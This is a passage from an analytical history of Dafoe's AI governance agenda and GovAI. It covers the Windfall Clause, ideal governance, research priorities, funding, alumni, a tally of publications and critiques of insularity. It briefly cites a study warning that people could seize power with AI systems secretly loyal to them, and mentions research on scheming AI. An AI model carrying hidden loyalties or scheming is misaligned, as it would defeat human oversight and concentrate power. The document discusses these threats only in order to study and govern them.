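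Directors have to act in the interests of their company, so they need a legal justification for promising to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts mostly defer to directors' business judgement but expect donations to be reasonable, and they use the 10 per cent limit on tax-deductible gifts as a guide. The company in the table would exceed that limit.

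O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare the promise to share options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually brought him over $5.3 billion, far more than the whole company was worth at the time. A salary of that size would have been absurd, but granting the options was probably reasonable. Signing could also help a company straight away by attracting staff and customers and making governments less hostile.

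In their worked example, a company has a 1 per cent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060. They discount by 10 per cent a year, multiplying by 0.9 for each year, and get an expected cost in 2019 of about $650 million. That is about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The more usual method of dividing by 1.1 gives about $1.1 billion, which a very large company could still defend.

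The expected cost depends much more on the probability and date of payment than on the method used to calculate it. If the company had a 10 per cent chance of owing the same amounts from ten years after signing, O'Keefe and colleagues' method would give an expected cost of about $170 billion. The legal argument therefore works best for companies that are unlikely ever to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that companies will be less willing to sign once they have a clear prospect of a windfall, so they call the project time-sensitive.

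They also discuss ways the clause might fail. A company could try to move its profits to a subsidiary, but the contract can cover subsidiaries. It could sell its AI to a company that hasn't signed, but the price would count as profit. A harder problem is that investors may prefer companies that keep all their profits, which would put those that sign at a disadvantage. Paying in shares instead of cash might help, because new investors could then have a prior claim on profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the project may not be worth pursuing if such effects are unavoidable.

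The most serious problem is enforcement. A company whose profits were 3 per cent of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth, and it might be able to bribe or threaten the people meant to enforce its promise. Governments could tax the windfall instead, with more democratic legitimacy and stronger powers to collect. But a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of one country, and O'Keefe and colleagues doubted that a global tax was politically feasible. They also support taxation, so the clause is best seen as insurance in case governments fail to act.

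The Windfall Clause report names no company that had signed such a clause, and no leading AI company had publicly done so by early 2025. The closest industry precedent it cites is OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure, which limited the first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. The Windfall Clause would be harder to undo because the company would owe the money under a contract with an outside body.

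An older case shows why waiting for voluntary generosity may be unwise. A mining company in the Belgian Congo made huge profits from uranium for the atomic bomb, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

### Why the cluster stayed small

Dafoe called ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in the agenda and among people working on AI governance. Studying it required more disciplines than the small Oxford group could supply. He wanted scholars of ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion to study values, and political scientists and economists to study institutions. He advised the AI governance community to learn from these experts and recruit them, rather than "trying to reinvent good governance".

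Recruiting researchers would have been difficult even with enough money. A political scientist can compare how existing constitutions have worked, but nobody can observe a world AI agency or experiment with one. A proposed constitution might go untested for decades. People who feared an imminent catastrophe also had reason to work on safety or arms control first.

The Windfall Clause is the cluster's most developed proposal because its designers could draw on tax brackets and company law. But O'Keefe and colleagues deliberately left aside who should control advanced AI, which they considered a more complex question than who should benefit from it. The proposal therefore doesn't resolve the conflict between security and autonomy.

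### Later attempts

The forum essay *What if AI development goes well* credits Dafoe with first identifying AI ideal governance as a sub-field. It makes the subject more concrete with questions such as what a private laboratory committed to safety would put in its constitution.

Four years after the agenda, Karnofsky asked the same question in *Ideal governance (for companies, countries and more)* for a practical reason. The heads of more than three organisations with very high stakes, such as AI companies, had told him they were struggling to choose a governance structure. Under an ordinary corporate structure, shareholders would control decisions that affect everyone. A non-profit board would answer to nobody in particular and make it hard to raise money, and founders who kept most of the votes would be close to dictators. Giving everyone in the world a vote seemed unworkable for a small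 company. Karnofsky wanted to send these leaders to an expert but didn't know of one.

The agenda lists some less common institutional designs that an expert might consider. One is to pick 1,000 citizens at random and pay them to study a decision for several months before voting. Another is quadratic voting, which lets people buy extra votes on the issues they care about most, at a rising price. If the price is the square of the number of votes, two votes cost 4 credits and five cost 25. Suppose 60 people mildly support a proposal and cast two votes each, while 40 strongly oppose it and cast five each. The proposal loses by 200 votes to 120, although it would have won an ordinary vote. Quadratic voting therefore gives some protection against tyranny of the majority, but a determined minority could also use it to block a necessary safety rule.

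Karnofsky knew of little literature beyond the theory of voting, and asked readers to tell him what he had missed. Dafoe had already pointed out that political scientists and theorists study the design of constitutions, so Karnofsky's difficulty suggests that AI governance researchers and political scientists still had little contact, more than it suggests a lack of research. He wanted more economic theory and case studies of unusual structures, even in cooperatives and shared houses, where some of the ideas could be tested on a small scale.

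In 2025 researchers returned to the subject with more urgency. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that making AI safe would leave other problems unsolved, including who controls the resources of space and what rights digital minds should have. The same year, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warned that a few people could seize power with AI systems loyal only to them. It recommended auditing systems for secret loyalties and giving several parties access to the most capable ones, which would act as constitutional checks on leaders who no longer needed human soldiers or officials.

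### Whose ideal

Under any of these proposals, someone has to decide what counts as ideal. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to an early attempt to work out how states could adopt protection from existential risk as a policy. They ask in their subtitle whether this means "safeguarding humanity or globalising power".

The same doubt applies to the agenda's own question, "What would we cooperate to build if we could?" Dafoe wanted researchers to understand people from different backgrounds, so that proposals would appeal to people around the world. He also wanted proposals to suit powerful stakeholders, who could otherwise block them. These aims can conflict. Unlike a farmer in Bangladesh, the American government and a few companies could stop a plan they disliked, so any plan that survives may leave them in charge.

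Even a simple promise to share money requires a choice about what is fair. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether each country or each person should get an equal share of a windfall. If the $409 billion in the earlier example were split equally among the 193 members of the United Nations, each would receive about $2.1 billion, which is around $200,000 for every inhabitant of Tuvalu and $1.50 for every inhabitant of India. An equal division among people would give everyone about $50.

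O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to give people a say in how the money is distributed, including electing the distributors, letting intergovernmental bodies influence them, and allowing individuals to challenge them in court. A worldwide election would give the most weight to populous countries, while an intergovernmental body would give the most weight to governments, including unelected ones.

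## Choosing questions, training researchers and judging the agenda's influence

At the end of the agenda's overview, Dafoe advises researchers to prioritize questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their own abilities and interests.

### The selection rule

Effective altruists often use importance, tractability and neglectedness to compare causes such as malaria and factory farming. Dafoe adapts the three tests to research questions:

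- A question is more likely to be important if the answer could reveal a crucial consideration, which is a fact or argument that would change the overall plan, or if it bears directly on an urgent policy decision.
- It is more likely to be tractable if the researcher can describe a promising and well-defined way to study it, can tackle it in isolation, or can reduce it to questions of fact.
- It is more likely to be neglected if the answer wouldn't directly add to one particular actor's profit or power, and if established research communities don't study it. A company will pay to learn how to sell more advertising, but nobody earns much by designing a treaty.

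The other two tests depend on the person. In economics, a person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would. Suppose a lawyer could write six useful studies of antitrust law in a year or build four models of AI races, while an economist could write one study or build two models. The lawyer is better at both. If each splits the year evenly, together they produce 3.5 studies and three models. If the economist only builds models and the lawyer spends a quarter of the year on them, they still produce three models, but the number of studies rises to 4.5.

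This is a good reason not to rank the questions, since the lawyer and the economist should choose different ones. A ranking would also go out of date as people followed it, because a question is no longer neglected once fifty readers have taken it up. Dafoe's own reason, given in the preface, was that people should specialise. He gave similar advice in his 2018 interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said newcomers should get a feel for the field rather than look for the single most neglected problem. They should then consider their background, their interests, any neglected idea they might have, and the scholars or policymakers they would feel most comfortable among.

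The agenda's simplest advice is to begin with whatever questions "most grab you, and start furiously working". This is practical, because newcomers can't judge how important a question is until they have spent months reading. But people are often drawn to what they already know how to do, and Dafoe's test of tractability also favours questions that come with a method. A survey researcher who followed this advice would run a survey, and hardly anyone would choose to design a constitution for a world AI agency. If nobody chose a neglected topic like this, Dafoe could fill the gap only by hiring or persuading individual researchers.

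### A small group with many applicants

GovAI's annual reports show how few people were available to answer all these questions.

| Year | Researchers | Affiliates and collaborators | Fellows | Funders thanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5, full-time | No figure | None yet | Open Philanthropy, Leverhulme Trust, Future of Life Institute |
| 2019 | 7 | 16 | 5 | Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute, Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative |
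| 2020 | 9 | 21 | 7 | Open Philanthropy, Future of Life Institute, European Research Council |

In 2019 GovAI received over 250 applications for its first five fellowships, so it accepted at most 2 per cent. GovAI put its acceptance rate for 2020 at around 5 per cent, which implies roughly 140 applicants for seven places. The group's capacity to hire and supervise seems to have limited how many people it took on. In its report for 2018, GovAI said it was working to expand its hiring capacity to meet demand. By then it had the equivalent of one and a half project managers, with Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung sharing the work.

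Open Philanthropy supplied most of GovAI's money. Its £13.3 million grant in 2018 went to the whole Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI's other grants that year were $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $250,000 from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund for work with Baobao Zhang. A forum reference page, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, lists grants to GovAI up to July 2022 of nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy's share of that total is about four-fifths. In June 2025 it recommended another $2.8 million, partly to develop a "talent pipeline", according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*.

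### Where they went next

GovAI's *Team* page gave these posts for fourteen members of the first cohort in 2024:

| Employer | People and posts |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Allan Dafoe, director of frontier safety and governance; Joslyn Barnhart and Andrew Trask, senior research scientists |
| Governments | Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute; Hiski Haukkala, secretary general at the office of Finland's president |
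| Universities | Jeffrey Ding at George Washington University and Baobao Zhang at Syracuse, both assistant professors of political science |
| Research organisations | Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, directors at GovAI; Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI; Ulrike Franke, senior fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations |
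| Their own organisations | Toby Shevlane, head of the AI forecasting company Mantic; Brian Tse, head of Concordia Consulting |

Robert Trager, who joined as a visiting researcher in 2020, was co-directing the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Some people had already moved on by the time of GovAI's report for 2020, which lists O'Keefe at OpenAI, Peter Cihon at the software company GitHub, and Carrick Flynn and Remco Zwetsloot at CSET, a think tank in Washington.

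This is an impressive record for such a small group, but it is flattering because the page lists people who kept a connection with GovAI and leaves out anyone who gave up on the field. GovAI also didn't train everyone on the page. Haukkala joined in 2019 as a policy expert and Trager as a senior visitor, so they would probably have had influential careers anyway. GovAI reported for 2025 that more recent alumni had gone to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

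### The value outside the written work

Dafoe came to see these careers as a large part of the purpose of research. In his 2020 essay, he criticised the "product model", in which funders pay for a written answer to a specific question. He thought this model suited research on a Covid-19 vaccine, where everyone knows what the product should do. For AI governance, he estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the value lay outside the written product.

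Dafoe reasoned that research has its effect in two stages. It first creates assets, which later help a chief executive, general or diplomat to make an important decision about AI well. Papers are only one such asset. Doing research also makes the researcher more competent, teaches experts from other disciplines about AI, gives prestige to people with thoughtful views on long-term risks, and helps the field to find, train and place junior staff. Dafoe called this the "field building model". For instance, a paper on export controls might change no law, but its author might be advising a minister five years later.

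He thought the written product's share was higher in AI safety, though still below half. He also expected that share to rise in governance as problems became clearer and more urgent, up to the point where somebody has to draft the constitution of an important new institution. By that reasoning, the 80 per cent should have fallen since 2020, because governments now need the text of actual rules. He still advised researchers to concentrate on writing good papers. Similarly, governments choose which basic science to fund on the merits of the research, although much of what the country gains is trained people.

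*Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, describes several accounts of how research helps from other members of the group. Leung focused on the decisions of people who develop AI and of those who shape their environment, including laboratories, legislatures and markets. Garfinkel thought people could have influence by becoming decision-makers or getting close to them, by spreading good ideas that decision-makers will pick up, or by thinking of good ideas and making them credible. The last of these routes is closest to the product model.

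The 80 per cent is a guess, and nobody has shown how to measure it. Readers who can check a paper's argument still can't tell how much its author's judgement has improved. It is even harder to know what would have happened without the research. Leung might have reached the British government by another route, and a fellowship that accepts so few applicants will choose people who were likely to succeed anyway.

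One possible check is to compare the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but the first two years produced only twelve fellows. If nine of them later worked in AI governance, compared with six of the twelve best unsuccessful applicants, the difference would be weak evidence that the fellowship mattered. Even if it had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the fellows' favour about one time in five.

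Dafoe also had an interest in the answer, because he was raising money for a research group and his estimate implies that funders should support it even if its papers change nothing. This doesn't make him wrong, and his comparison with basic science is reasonable. But by his estimate, a count of papers can test only the smaller part of what he claimed for the work.

### Sorting the publications

The papers can at least show which of the agenda's topics the group took up. GovAI's lists of main publications for 2018, 2019 and 2020 have 10, 11 and 13 entries. They cover 26 different publications, since eight of the 34 entries repeat work from an earlier list, often because a manuscript had since appeared in a journal or at a conference.

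| Topic in the agenda | Publications | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mapping technical possibilities | Two on the offence-defence balance; data efficiency; cooperative AI | 4 |
| 2. Assessing AI progress | Survey of AI researchers | 1 |
| 3. AI safety | None | 0 |
| 4. Domestic and mass politics | Two on the American opinion survey; privacy technology | 3 |
| 5. International political economy | Two on China; intellectual property; antitrust; strategic assets | 5 |
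| 6. International security | Malicious use of AI; a reading list; Leung's thesis; verifiable claims | 4 |
| 7. Values and principles | Policy aims for superintelligent AI | 1 |
| 8. Institutions and mechanisms | Vulnerable world hypothesis; Windfall Clause; centralised governance; ethics statements at a conference | 4 |
| 9. Positive visions | A case for conditional optimism about AI | 1 |
| No single topic | The agenda itself; vulnerability to existential risks; near-term and long-term priorities | 3 |

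Politics therefore has 12 publications, ideal governance has six and the technical landscape has five, but seven of the placements are doubtful. The two papers on the offence-defence balance and the one on centralised governance could go under international security. The report on malicious use and the paper on privacy technology could count as technical. The paper on ethics statements concerns the NeurIPS conference's rule that authors must discuss the wider effects of their research, which fits no topic well. The case for optimism is closer to a general introduction. Depending on these choices, politics has 10 to 15 publications, the technical landscape has three to seven and ideal governance has three to six, so politics has the most in every case.

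The 2019 list alone shows a similar pattern. Four of its 11 entries concern politics, three the technical landscape and three ideal governance, and one frames the field as a whole. Counting the paper on centralised governance under security instead would give politics five entries and ideal governance two.

The count differs most from the agenda on safety, to which Dafoe gave more pages than to any other topic. This is probably because the Future of Humanity Institute had a separate programme on AI safety. The count leaves out short articles, such as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's on structural risk, and the two technical reports of 2019, one on standards and one on stable agreements. Adding the reports would put politics further ahead.

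Four other academic papers on the list for 2020 fall outside the agenda. Three concern war and coercion, including one on whether votes for women made democracies more peaceful, and the fourth is about tracing genetically engineered germs to their makers. Dafoe had studied war for years before he turned to AI, and he evidently continued to do so afterwards.

Some work is also unpublished, so published lists cannot include it. GovAI mentions that Garfinkel wrote internal documents on arguments about AI risk in 2019 and shared many of them with Open Philanthropy. Maas notes that a significant part of the field's key work is unpublished, and estimates that his review covers at best about 70 per cent of the research on many questions.

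The agenda is so broad that most papers on AI and politics would fit somewhere in it, so the good fit between the list and the agenda is not evidence of influence. For example, Armstrong and colleagues published their race model in 2013, five years before the agenda, and it fits topic 6 perfectly.

### Which came first

At least six of the nine other publications on the 2018 list existed in some form before version 1.0 of the agenda, which is a further reason for doubt. Grace and colleagues published their survey of AI researchers in May 2017, two months before Dafoe finished his first draft. The report on malicious uses of AI came out in February 2018 and Ding's report on China in March, and Zwetsloot's reading list dates from July. Dafoe also cites early versions of the paper on how the offence-defence balance scales and of his chapter with Bostrom and Flynn.

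The draft may still have influenced some of them, because colleagues could read it from the summer of 2017. But the survey was finished before then. The agenda seems to have partly described work the group was already doing.

The agenda's influence on later work is harder to judge because many of the same people wrote both the questions and the answers. Dafoe asked what researchers could learn from past attempts to control a technology, and Leung's 2019 thesis took up that question. But he also thanks Leung in the agenda for comments, conversations and related work, so her research may have prompted the question rather than followed from it.

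Cooperative AI shows the clearest sequence from a question in the agenda to later work. Dafoe asked in 2018 whether AI could help rivals cooperate. In 2020 he and colleagues from DeepMind and elsewhere published a paper that turned this question into a programme of technical problems. According to GovAI's review of 2021, the paper led to a $15 million foundation. Even here, the foundation followed from the paper rather than directly from the agenda, and the paper depended on computer scientists who had their own interest in how AI agents interact.

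There are other signs that people listened to GovAI's researchers, whether or not the agenda had guided their choice of subject. GovAI says the Windfall Clause inspired the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, to start a project on shared prosperity. GovAI members also helped write a guide for authors facing the new NeurIPS rule. It had over 14,000 views, while the conference received about 12,000 abstracts. Ding and Toner testified to the US Congress about Chinese AI in 2019.

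### Readers outside the group

Better evidence of the agenda's influence comes from people who did not help write it. Just over eight months after version 1.0, Perry and Uuk's *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (2019) used Dafoe's three clusters to define the field. It then argued that researchers were asking which policies would reduce the risks of AI but neglecting how governments make policies and how a good proposal changes on its way into law.

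Perry and Uuk imagined a "Policy X" that would set up a limited AI system to watch for dangerous AI projects. Legislators might reject it or alter it beyond recognition, and the agency in charge might later use the system for other purposes. The politics would also depend on the kind of policy. A basic income moves wealth between classes, so it would probably divide the whole country. Most voters would ignore a safety standard, and the dispute over it would largely stay among regulators, experts and businesses. Perry and Uuk wanted a new subfield to study such differences. They acknowledged that Dafoe touches on policymaking, for example when he discusses public opinion, but they identified a gap where he had dropped the policy cluster.

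The agenda did influence them, since they needed its clusters to explain what was missing. It is less clear that it had reached a new audience, because Uuk worked with Effective Altruism Estonia, so at least one of the two belonged to the community Dafoe had written for.

AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course that grew out of effective altruism, used the agenda in its fourth week and commissioned a recording of Dafoe's sections on international security and ideal governance. Few courses would assign all 53 pages, and this one chose the parts that deal most with relations between states. By autumn 2025, another governance course was giving students a more recent overview by Dafoe, his 2022 handbook chapter.

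Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone examined the agenda's definition of transformative AI, and Prunkl and Whittlestone examined its reasons for studying extreme risks. Discussions like these are better evidence of the agenda's influence than a citation count, since many authors cite an agenda only to show that a field exists.

### What became of the three clusters

Maas's review, *Advanced AI Governance*, shows which of Dafoe's categories were still in use five years later. It divides the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that recommends policies.

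| In the agenda | Nearest equivalent in Maas's review |
|---|---|
| Technical landscape | "Technical parameters", with a subsection that keeps the old name |
| AI politics | Who will develop AI and under what conditions; which actors matter, what powers they have and how others can influence them |
| Ideal governance | No part of its own; lessons from ethics and political theory, and advice on designing institutions |
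| No cluster | Priorities for policy and concrete proposals |

Policy was thus treated separately again, while ideal governance no longer was. Maas also goes into much more detail, listing powers for legislatures, courts, chip suppliers, standards bodies, activists and others, whereas Dafoe mostly asks how such actors might behave. Even so, Maas found that researchers had produced more organised work on the problem than on specific proposals.

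Some of Dafoe's language lasted longer than his structure. In the agenda he describes governance systems as "including norms, policies, laws, processes, and institutions". Maas's definition of the field contains the same five nouns in the same order. Maas had been close to the group from the start, and Dafoe thanks him in the agenda, so the shared wording may show continuity within one circle more than the spread of an idea.

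GovAI stopped using the clusters too. Its report for 2021 groups publications by discipline or method, such as economics, history and surveys. GovAI says on its website that the agenda "helped define and shape the nascent field", but the site now organises its research around four other questions: how developers can act responsibly, how governments can regulate them, what international coordination can achieve, and how access to computing power affects outcomes. All four could have come from the agenda, but they concern decisions that companies and governments already face.

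Other lists of questions have appeared since. *AI governance and strategy*, by Barnard and Robertson, collects research agendas by theme, with a short account of past work and some open questions for each. It concentrates on the questions Barnard thought most important, especially those where further work would be most useful. Dafoe deliberately avoided giving this kind of guidance, but later writers evidently saw a need for it.

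### Leaving Oxford

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior post. The university told GovAI that he couldn't hold both this post and his Oxford one, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his appointment there. GovAI decided to become an independent non-profit. It had already considered doing so because it expected less administration and most of its members worked elsewhere. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives these reasons.

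A reader of that announcement objected that GovAI would have a conflict of interest. One of its leaders would now work for DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and GovAI intended to study AI regulation, which could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI agreed that such conflicts mattered. It planned a board with no majority from industry, government or academia, and said that anyone with a clear conflict would withdraw from the decision. The reader later retracted a claim that Alphabet had to maximise its share price, but stood by the main objection.

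Rules requiring leaders to withdraw from decisions work best for a single decision, such as whether to publish a ranking of AI companies. They help less when a leader's outside job gradually affects which questions seem worth asking. Dafoe's role did change, however. When GovAI relaunched, he advised it as president while Garfinkel ran it. By 2024, Dafoe was one of many affiliates, and none of the five listed board members worked for an AI company.

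Independence also protected GovAI from the problems at its former home, the Future of Humanity Institute. The institute reports that the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. GovAI, which had raised $3.8 million in the year it left, could hire freely. In its *Annual Report 2025*, GovAI calls 2025 its most productive year yet for research.

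### One community and a few funders

Critics have asked whether the wider field is too closed. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four places where this community maintains itself: web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

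GovAI fits this description well. Dafoe's essay on the 80 per cent and Garfinkel's on economic growth each won a prize on the Effective Altruism Forum. Members gave six talks at effective altruism conferences in 2018, advised newcomers through 80,000 Hours, and surveyed AI researchers to produce forecasts. Dafoe lists prestige for people with thoughtful views on long-term risks among the assets that research should create. He saw this as preparation for decisions that somebody will have to make, though a critic could describe the same activity as a community promoting its own members.

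Ahmed and colleagues stress the money that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, shortly before his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, but the first cohort had finished its work by then. The relevant funder for that cohort is Open Philanthropy, which provided most of the funding, received some of the unpublished research, and employed Holden Karnofsky, one of the people Dafoe especially thanks in the agenda.

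Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how this can distort research. In a small circle of friends, colleagues and funders, people may mistake agreement for truth. The article cites researchers who compare studies of scheming AI with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. It also gives the case for a close community, in which people who trust one another can share results quickly, while even a fast conference takes about three months to review a paper. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

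That article is mostly about technical safety, and the defence based on speed is weaker for governance. A safety technique may work even if its inventors talk only to each other, but a treaty needs the support of governments that share few of the community's assumptions. Researchers who have never had to persuade an outsider will be badly prepared to propose a treaty.

GovAI had some protection against this. It published in established journals such as *International Organization*, and its early funders included the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council, which have no special connection with effective altruism. The economists Daron Acemoğlu and Joseph Stiglitz took part in its 2020 webinars. That year it also co-organised a workshop on the wider effects of AI research, whose speakers included Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, both known for their work on the harms of existing systems.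 However, inviting critics to speak does not in itself give them a say in choosing the research questions, and GovAI's main source of funding stayed the same.

Funding is also concentrated partly because of Dafoe's selection rule. If researchers look for questions that add to nobody's profit or power and that universities neglect, few people will want to pay for the answers. Those who do will mostly be philanthropists who already think the questions are important. A field that starts this way will depend on its funders' judgement of what matters until others share it.

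A shared background also does not show that the community's views are false. Ahmed and colleagues want people to understand its culture in order to evaluate its claims, but people still have to examine the arguments. Members of the group sometimes questioned those arguments publicly. In a 2020 interview for 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel argued that the classic case for catastrophic AI accidents often relied on toy thought experiments and vague abstractions such as "optimisation power", and that it was unclear whether these were strong evidence. He still thought work on AI safety and governance was very valuable, and he became GovAI's acting director the following year.
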